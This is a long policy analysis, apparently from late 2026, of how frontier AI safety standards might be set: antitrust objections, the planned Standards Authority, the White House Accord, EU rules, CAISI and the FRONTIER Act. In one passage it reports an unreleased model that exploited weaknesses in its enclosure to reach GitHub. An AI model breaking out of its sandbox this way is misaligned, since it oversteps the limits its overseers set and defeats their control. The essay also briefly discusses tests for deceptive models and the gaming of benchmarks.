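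Amodei and OpenAI disagreed less than it seemed. Amodei combined shared standards and speed limits in one step, but only the speed limits clearly need an antitrust waiver. OpenAI was mostly talking about safety work that the law already allows.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded on 15 September, stressing that he was giving a personal opinion. He did not name Anthropic. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". On this view, new rules would raise costs for newcomers, while an exemption would spare the established companies from competing with one another. That is a good reason to distrust the combination, but a weaker reason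 to refuse a waiver limited to, say, exchanging the results of dangerous-capability tests.

Two officials from the previous administration also saw no need for an exemption. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate safety work needs none "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products.

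The Justice Department was more welcoming, at least in tone. In April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would still pursue unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who by then led the antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI. He said any frontier developer that wanted a meeting would get one, but none had asked. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies did approach Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than the one in Amodei's essay.

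The companies have some reason to want more certainty. In late 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration among competitors without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to cover AI safety in any new version. A company can also submit its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to sue. But guidance and letters do not bind the states or private plaintiffs.

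On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' endorsements as the acceptance, and they cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The suit may fail because courts require signs of an actual agreement, and several executives praising the same idea may not be enough. But it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against asking for permission in public. This is unfortunate because outsiders can examine a public request more easily than a private arrangement.

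A law would avoid most of the antitrust risk. Felstead argues that if Congress ordered developers to stop at a certain capability, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy. Amodei moved in that direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlined legislation that would include audits and speed limits.

### The cartel objection

The harshest response to Amodei's essay came from Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere. In a blog post on 13 September, he accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as accepting that AI needs guardrails, but he disputed who should draft them, who should have a say and whom they would benefit. Conservatives made a similar case. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that heavy rules would crush new companies and might also hurt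 open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's.

The word "cartel" fits a joint slowdown better than it fits shared standards. Four leading companies that agree to improve their products more slowly are restricting output, whatever their motives. A shared test doesn't restrict output by itself, but it can still hurt small companies. If a full set of tests costs $5 million for each model, Google could easily afford it, while a start-up might have to give up a release. The standards body could limit this harm by applying the expensive tests only to the most capable models.

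The choice of what to require matters even more. Suppose a standard requires that developers be able to withdraw a model after release. A company that runs its model on its own computers can comply easily, but one that lets people download its model can't, so the clause would exclude its whole approach. There are real safety reasons for such a clause, since nobody can repair a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies, but there was also a safety argument against plastic conduit. Because good and bad motives would lead to the same text, outsiders need to judge the clause by the evidence for it rather than by its proposers' motives, and the companies that would lose need a chance to answer that evidence.

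Cohere competes with the companies it criticises and would gain if customers distrusted them, but Gomez may still be right about who should take part. His objection is a better argument for giving smaller developers a vote than for having no standard.

### Roles for competing developers

Rivals on a standards body have both technical knowledge and a reason to look for one another's weaknesses. An academic who suspects that a test favors Google's models may let it pass, but an engineer at OpenAI has good reason to object, and knows from training similar models how a developer might game the test. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to probe each other's models for vulnerabilities, with a promise not to keep the other's data. The agreement would cover only models already on sale, so it would not catch problems before release.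 Musk has proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release.

Developers probably face the least legal risk when their role is to be tested. The standards body can test each company's models under a separate contract, report the results to that company, and publish a summary when each model is released. The developers then learn nothing about one another's plans. To keep the risk low, a failed test should not oblige any other company to stop work.

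Advisers can supply most of the expertise. Under *Allied Tube*, companies may argue for the rule they want as long as they do not control the decision. The body can reduce the remaining danger by publishing the companies' submissions and having its own staff check the technical claims. An adviser from Anthropic may call a test impractical when it is only expensive, and a rival's adviser may be the most likely to point this out.

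A minority vote gives developers more reason to take part, but whether they can block a rule depends on how many seats they hold. For safety standards, ANSI's usual test of balance allows no interest group more than a third of the seats. On a committee of 12 that needs a two-thirds majority, four developers could neither pass a rule on their own nor block one that the other eight supported. Five developers could block any rule by voting together. The committee also has to count developers' allies as part of the developer group, since Allied Tube's recruits included its sales agents. According to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, so a Microsoft employee who took a seat as a business customer would not really balance an OpenAI vote.

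Funding the body creates little antitrust risk by itself, provided that no developer can threaten to withdraw its money. Developers should not choose voters and pay their expenses, as the steel companies did. Consumer groups and academics may need money to attend, and the body can pay them from a common fund that no developer controls.

Competitors should not interpret the standard or judge whether a rival has met it. James did his damage through a single interpretation, without changing the code, and the dealers on the NASD's committees could help decide cases against their competitors. AI standards will need a lot of interpretation because the models change quickly. If a developer asks whether a new kind of safeguard satisfies an old clause, staff who don't work for its competitors should answer, and the body should publish the answer with reasons.

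## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a private American body to test the most capable AI models before release. Ten weeks later Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a similar body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had kept much of Hassabis's idea but left out the government supervision he had included.

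### Hassabis's design

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asked the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, under federal oversight. The industry would provide most of the funding, because large-scale testing needs expensive researchers and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers let anyone download and change their models. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he added that independent members should form a majority of the board and include winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

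The Authority would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set thresholds on them. A model that met the thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from and whether or not people could download it. Other models, including most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. This partly answers the complaint that safety rules overburden small companies, since a start-up would face no tests until it had built one of the world's most capable models.

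Hassabis wanted the body to update its thresholds regularly as AI improves. If that means raising them, a model could drop out of the scheme while remaining as dangerous as before. For example, a model that can help someone build a biological weapon might meet the threshold in 2026. By 2028, a free model with the same ability might fall below a higher threshold, and nobody would have to test it. Hassabis told Axios that open-source models might pose grave biological and nuclear threats within 18 months. The body could avoid the problem by tying some thresholds to particular dangerous abilities instead of to the best current models.

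At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Kahn described this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording would let a developer share a model only three days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis wrote that this requirement "could quickly follow", but he gave no date and did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough.

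The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. On national security matters, the body would work with federal agencies and the National Labs, the government's research laboratories. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would help design the first tests, and he set no date for that stage to end. Eventually the body would write its own "held-out" tests, whose questions developers never see. Secrecy matters because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, even by accident, and the model's score then overstates its ability.

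The compulsory test would also miss models that a company uses only internally. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was supposed to work without access to the wider internet. It was instructed to post a result on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so it spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its enclosure until it reached the site. A review 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent this. A foreign government could also build a model for its own military and never submit it, since it would have no interest in selling the model to Americans.

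Hassabis included one much stronger power. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

### Support and objections

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of rival companies and European officials, according to Axios. The government also helped his case in June when it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". Compared with that, a predictable test by a private body probably looked attractive to developers.

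Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea. Kahn reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful" and that Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also supported it, although he has generally opposed regulating technology. He thought a private body would be better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version of the plan in which the SEC would oversee the new body, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it.

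These supporters did not all want the same thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a government agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) recounts that when Amodei set out a plan for legislation in November, Sacks attacked it as "regulatory capture", arguing that only large companies could absorb the fixed costs. Sacks may have liked Hassabis's proposed body more because it would be private than because of its tests.

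Some critics rejected self-regulation altogether. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said it was "not viable" because it creates conflicts of interest, and the technology analyst Carmi Levy called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap". Hassabis wanted federal oversight and an independent majority on the board, which would partly address these objections.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a non-profit AI safety organisation, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but he said that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards.

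Bengio was right to press this point. Without a timetable, companies could keep saying that the tests needed more work, and they would have some influence over that work because they would be paying for it and helping to design the tests. A roadmap could reverse the burden of proof, for example by making the tests compulsory a year after the launch unless the supervising agency found them unreliable.

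Another objection concerns the motives of the leading companies. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Karpf (2026) agreed with him in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The same question applies to a standards body, because the leading companies could write rules that suit the way they already work.

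### Going ahead without the government

The three companies began discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The companies had wanted to work with the government, and the White House had drafted an executive order, but the order stalled.

Accounts differ slightly on why the order was delayed. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it did not win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both could be true, since opposition from two such powerful companies would have given doubtful officials a reason to hold back.

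The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find consensus within the industry before it would get involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. This condition nearly gave Meta and Nvidia a veto, because they could prevent consensus by continuing to object.

On 24 September, The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Some of their representatives were still optimistic about a later relationship with the government.

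The phrase "without oversight" understates how much the loss of government involvement damages the plan. Hassabis had proposed a voluntary stage followed by a compulsory one, and only a public authority can keep a failing model off the market. Nothing definite now follows the voluntary stage, so Bengio's roadmap has no mandatory scheme to lead to. The Standards Authority's reported tasks do not include coordinating a slowdown. If it did coordinate one, the slowdown would be a private agreement among competitors to hold back products, which antitrust law treats harshly.

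### What the authority would do

The authority's planned work, as Asianet Newsable describes it, is fairly modest. It would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also define how the developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments.

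That last task may be the most useful in the short term. If two companies promise to test a model "before deployment", one may mean before it sells the model to the public, and the other before its own engineers start using it. A shared definition would let an outsider see who had kept the promise. The companies could agree on it quickly, and it would need no laboratory, though it would not make a weak promise stronger.

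Public incident reports would let customers compare developers, but developers might be franker in confidential ones. The three companies have not announced which they want. If the authority collected confidential reports itself, it would duplicate the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, and a company might hesitate to report a mistake to the organisation that also qualifies its auditor.

Auditor qualifications would keep out people who do not understand the technology, but developers could still choose the most lenient qualified auditor. The payment card council had the same weakness. The obvious remedy is for the authority to assign and pay the auditors itself, but the reported plans do not include this.

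Members of the companies' working group disagreed over whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted the authority to run additional evaluations.

There is a good argument for letting the authority test models, because staff who run a test learn where it fails and can correct the standard before developers find the same weakness. But an organisation that tests against its own standard also has a reason not to admit that the standard is poor. If the authority and CAISI reached different conclusions about a model, its developer could quote the more favourable one. The two bodies would at least need to agree in advance on which body's result counts for which purpose.

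According to 李, the working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, though they could come under the standards later if their models reached the thresholds. The authority would choose the benchmarks used to determine whether a model had reached them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore influence when the standards began to apply to their competitors.

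Leaving out less capable models is sensible because it saves their developers money, but it would be a mistake to exclude those developers from the drafting, since they might later have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Some people in the industry feared this would happen, particularly to open-source developers. Hassabis's proposal had given open-source representatives seats on the board, but the authority's membership rules were still undecided in September.

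The authority's relationship with the Frontier Model Forum was also unclear. All three companies belong to the Forum, and 李 describes the authority as a more forceful body that could take part directly in testing. A workable division would leave confidential exchanges with the Forum and move all shared standards, including the Forum's new rating scale for jailbreaks, to the authority. The companies have not announced such a division. One person who had worked on Forum matters doubted that a new organisation would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public worry. The Forum promised an advisory board that never appeared, which gives that remark some support.

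### Candidates for the leadership

The working group had discussed Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, for chief executive of the authority. Its shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the venture capitalist David Friedberg. The group had not yet approached some of the candidates, and by late September it may have dropped others.

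Two possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find experts without competing ties. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and might one day seek the authority's recognition as an auditor. Both know the subject very well, and neither tie should stop them from giving advice. But under the rule American accountants adopted in 1973, anyone who voted on the standards would have to give up such posts first.

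Famous people may help the authority win attention in Washington, but their involvement will not make it independent if the companies can replace a chair for being too strict.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX signed a separate agreement, the Accord, at the White House. Two members of the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed the executive order, but both their companies signed the Accord, so they may have objected less to making safety promises than to having them enforced.

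The Accord has four layers of control. Each company puts technical controls on its models, an internal team monitors their safety, an outside auditor checks the company's work, and an independent committee of the company's board reviews whether it has complied. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord created no new legal requirements, though the government might later turn the commitments into law.

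The Accord also has no penalties, and it gives nobody power over a company that breaks its commitments. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported that day, in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, that President Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other." Dealers on the NASD's committees, by contrast, did have power over their rivals, and they misused it.

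If the six signatories write standards at their promised regular meetings, competitors will be negotiating directly with each other, perhaps without an independent board or staff present. They could instead agree to adopt the authority's standards, which would extend those standards to three more companies. Neither the companies nor the White House has explained how the two projects fit together.

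A task force that adopted its charter in October is responsible for the government's part in the Accord, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met the six companies on 3 December. The vice-chairs who attended included Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, who had criticised calls for an antitrust exemption in September.

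The meeting gave the Accord its first deadlines. The White House published them on one of its accounts on X, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports:

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
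| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls, and try to have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

The dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, which is an improvement on September. But the wording is loose. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement as saying only that a company "will aim to" hold the board meeting in time. The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", which the companies and the government had not fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). A company has to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

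The deadlines are also in an odd order. The companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards, so an auditor who starts promptly will have little to audit against. The standards will also be internal, so two companies could each pass an audit while following different rules, and a customer would learn little from comparing them. The planned authority is supposed to supply shared standards and qualified auditors, but at the earliest it will open just as the companies are choosing their auditors without its help.

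### Still no launch in December

By 6 December 2026, neither the three companies nor any major news organisation had confirmed that the authority existed. The companies' schedule ran into early 2027, so it was not yet late, though Hassabis had originally hoped for a working body before the end of 2026.

Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He plans to spend more time on policy, which might help the authority get started. But he no longer runs the AI operation whose models the authority would judge, so his support is now weaker evidence of what Google will accept.

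Meanwhile, the authority's three founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did not all make the same public commitments. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with several governments and other companies. The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards and to allow some independent testing of their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta did not sign and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge. Google's absence does not show that it is losing interest in shared standards, since a company can have many reasons for not signing a declaration.

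On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for compulsory rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the most advanced models. Companies would also have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, which would cover the cases that Hassabis's release test missed. Amodei welcomed the White House Accord but argued that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

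If Congress passed such a law, the authority could still write the tests that licensed organisations use, or decide who is competent to run them. Accounting's standards board has a similar role, writing rules that the SEC then recognises. But the law might give these jobs to an agency instead, and a company that expects this has less reason to spend heavily on the authority now.

### How separate would it be?

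By December, the authority's plans were reasonably clear on only one of the five points that decide whether a standards body is really separate from its industry.

| Point | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Planned authority, as reported in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Standards and tests for frontier models | Safety and security standards; no published charter |
| Board | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Candidates for chair discussed; seats and appointments unknown |
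| Money | Mostly from industry, under federal oversight | Amount and terms unknown |
| Technical staff | Strong enough to write tests without the developers | Candidates for scientific adviser discussed; staffing unknown |
| Power to sanction | None at first; later, no American release without a pass | Unknown, with no government backing |

The authority's purpose looks sound. None of its reported tasks involves lobbying or promoting AI, and the companies have other organisations for that, so they would lose nothing if the charter excluded both.

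Who chooses the board's independent directors matters more than how many there are. The companies' working group has been drawing up the lists of candidates, which is hard to avoid before the organisation exists, but this arrangement could become permanent. To prevent this, the founders could appoint the first board for a single fixed term and then let the independent directors choose their own successors, with no company able to dismiss anyone. API kept the power to approve the directors of its offshore safety centre, and outsiders have distrusted the centre ever since.

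The new body may start out with weaker funding than the Forum. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paid equal shares, the departure of one would remove a third of its income, compared with a sixth at the Forum. An authority that did its own testing would also need far more than the Forum's $3 million a year. With a budget like that of the nuclear industry's institute, about $110 million, each company would pay nearly $37 million. The companies could afford that, but one might threaten to stop paying after a bad result. They could reduce this risk, without waiting for Congress, by paying several years' money in advance into a fund that the board controls.

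Hassabis wanted the authority to have enough funding to attract excellent researchers and eventually to write tests that developers had not seen. Engineers borrowed from developers could help the authority start faster, but they would return to companies that want to know what is in the tests. At least the people who write the held-out tests therefore need to be permanent staff from the beginning.

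The largest gap is in the power to sanction, and Stan notes that the companies had not said what enforcement powers the authority would have. It could publish results or refuse to certify a model. If large customers insisted on a certificate, a refusal would hurt the developer's sales, but no such demand has appeared so far. A developer that disliked a result could also leave the authority and keep selling its models.

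Anthropic's own plans show that a voluntary rule can fall far short of what its author thinks necessary. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days, according to InfoCom. The shorter wait is understandable, because a company that waits three months alone may fall behind rivals that do not wait. Other founders would face the same pressure over any costly standard the authority wrote. Amodei concluded in the November essay, as Ya Libnan quotes it, that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

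## AI safety standards set or backed by public authorities

Several governments have started to write AI safety rules, or to commission or license others to write them. Developers advise on these rules but do not own the organisation that approves them. But public agencies are often slow and short of experts, and politicians can pressure them.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice.

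Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code. The European Commission, the EU's executive, organised and paid for the work. More than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others could comment on drafts but had no vote. The experts settled the text, and the Commission and the member states then judged whether it was adequate.

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, so it has to show compliance in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act. A developer that left the planned Standards Authority would face no comparable penalty.

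Developers still had better access than most, since the experts met them in separate workshops. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised this in 2025 as privileged access. The finished code also lets each developer define how much risk it will accept, as long as it justifies the choice. That may be because of lobbying, or because the science is too young for anyone to defend a single limit on acceptable risk.

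The code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before developers' duties began. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a 60-member Scientific Panel and a 174-member Advisory Forum to support enforcement, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Bengio, who helped write the code, sits on the panel and will therefore help enforce it. He has no model to sell, but he may be slow to see faults in rules he helped write.

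### Europe's technical standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the AI Act. The standards cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than frontier models themselves, but they are still a useful test of what happens when a government commissions standards from committees full of company employees.

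A joint committee of experts drafts the standards, and their employers mostly pay for their time. National standards bodies vote on the result. The European Commission then decides whether to recognise a standard, and a company that follows a recognised one is presumed to comply with the law. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own specifications instead.

Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and only 9% came from civil society. The committee's defenders can fairly reply that company engineers know how the products work, and that a 2022 EU rule allows only delegates of national standards bodies to approve standards the Commission has requested. But many members of the national committees that instruct those delegates also come from companies, so the vote may not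 correct the imbalance. The Commission can refuse to recognise a weak standard, but only if its own staff can identify the weakness.

The standards were due in April 2025. Late that year CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, but their target was still the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

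Revision is also slow. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* gives a review cycle of five years for standards from ISO, the main international standards body, and 3 to 12 years for those from the International Electrotechnical Commission. An ISO test for jailbreaks published in 2026 would come up for review in 2031.

### The American testing centre

In the United States, the Commerce Department's CAISI tests frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

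The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. OpenAI alone spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to ADM+S's *Red warning light*, an amount equal to the centre's annual budget roughly every five hours. These figures support the doubts some of the Standards Authority's planners had about the centre's resources.

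The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns lost the job in April 2026, within days of starting, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. A department official indicated that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has run the centre since then alongside his main job.

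It is reasonable to worry about regulators who come from a company their agency tests, but the American accounting reform of 1973 did not bar rule-writers for past work in the industry. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting the centre's independence or punishing the company.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White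 House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more of the money and attention it needs.

The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models behave, and in August Congress began asking why. Without these reports, the public can no longer check the companies' claims against a government inspector's findings, as it can in nuclear power. The companies can also limit what private evaluators see or stop using them.

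More money would not settle what to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for checking how safely agents act, even when they book a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so an agent that made a serious mistake along the way would still pass.

### Two kinds of audit

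American states have moved faster than Congress. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. According to Tam's *United States*, Illinois passed SB 315, under which independent auditors will check developers every year from 2028.

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft law under which an auditor would also judge whether the framework is good enough to deal with catastrophic risks and, if not, what the company should do differently.

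Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask each model 50 questions about making dangerous viruses, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 40 correctly. Under the Illinois law, the auditor would check that the developer asked the questions, counted the correct answers properly and added safeguards if the score required them. Under the Obernolte-Trahan proposal, the auditor could also object that the questions were too easy or that 40 was too high. Audits under the Illinois law would have the same weakness as those under the chemical industry's code, where auditors could not fail a plant for how much it polluted.

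Under the draft, the government would have licensed the auditors, which the draft called independent verification organisations. The testing centre would have been offered $100 million a year, ten times its current budget. The draft did not require companies to follow their auditors' recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would require this.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

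Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the verifiers. Each developer would write its own framework within those requirements and would have to draw on widely accepted industry methods, among other sources. This could give the Standards Authority's documents some legal weight. The offshore oil regulator borrowed API's standards in much the same way and became dependent on them.

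The bill uses both kinds of audit. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework. One that has spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its protections are adequate. These thresholds exempt small companies, but they are based on a company's size rather than the danger of its models, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could build a very dangerous model without facing the stricter audit.

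The verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is loose, because a developer that expects its model to cure several cancers could use the test to justify a considerable chance of disaster. The developer would also supply most of the evidence about both the benefits and the risk.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. The summary does not mention a general duty to follow a verifier's advice when the danger is not imminent, so the aide's promise seems to have been only partly kept.

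Developers would still hire their own verifiers, as in the payment card industry, where this arrangement gave assessors a reason to be lenient. The government could refuse or withdraw a licence, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. These measures offer more protection than the card council had, though a yearly report will not detect an individual lenient audit.

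By early December the bill had not become law. The July version had six sponsors from both parties and would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December. They call it the least prescriptive of three serious bills before Congress, with no binding federal safety standards.

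Any bill that does not pass by early January will have to start again in the next Congress, which the Democrats will control. They are keener on such laws, but President Trump could veto one. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he "has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry".

### Amodei's agency

Dario Amodei had asked for more than this in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and called for regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the government able to block or reverse a release.

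Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws. Amodei says this was because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created paperwork while missing the real risks. He thinks that changed when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that a frontier model could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He expects biological risks to follow soon.

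Under his plan, a qualified outside organisation would test every model above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Either way, the government would decide whether to stop a model, and could stop one only because of those four risks. The law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

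OpenAI's June policy blueprint called for mandatory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models, but said the centre should not be able to "approve or block deployments". A bad result would then put pressure on a developer only through embarrassment, and only if the centre published it.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that critics fear all these plans would favour the largest developers. Amodei's threshold would exempt most small companies, but a computing threshold can miss a small but dangerous model from an efficient developer.

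The aviation comparison also shows the risk of letting companies check their own products. The FAA lets employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work because they know the aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators concluded that the agency had delegated too much to Boeing and supervised it too little. A federal AI agency with a budget like CAISI's would be under even more pressure to let developers test themselves.

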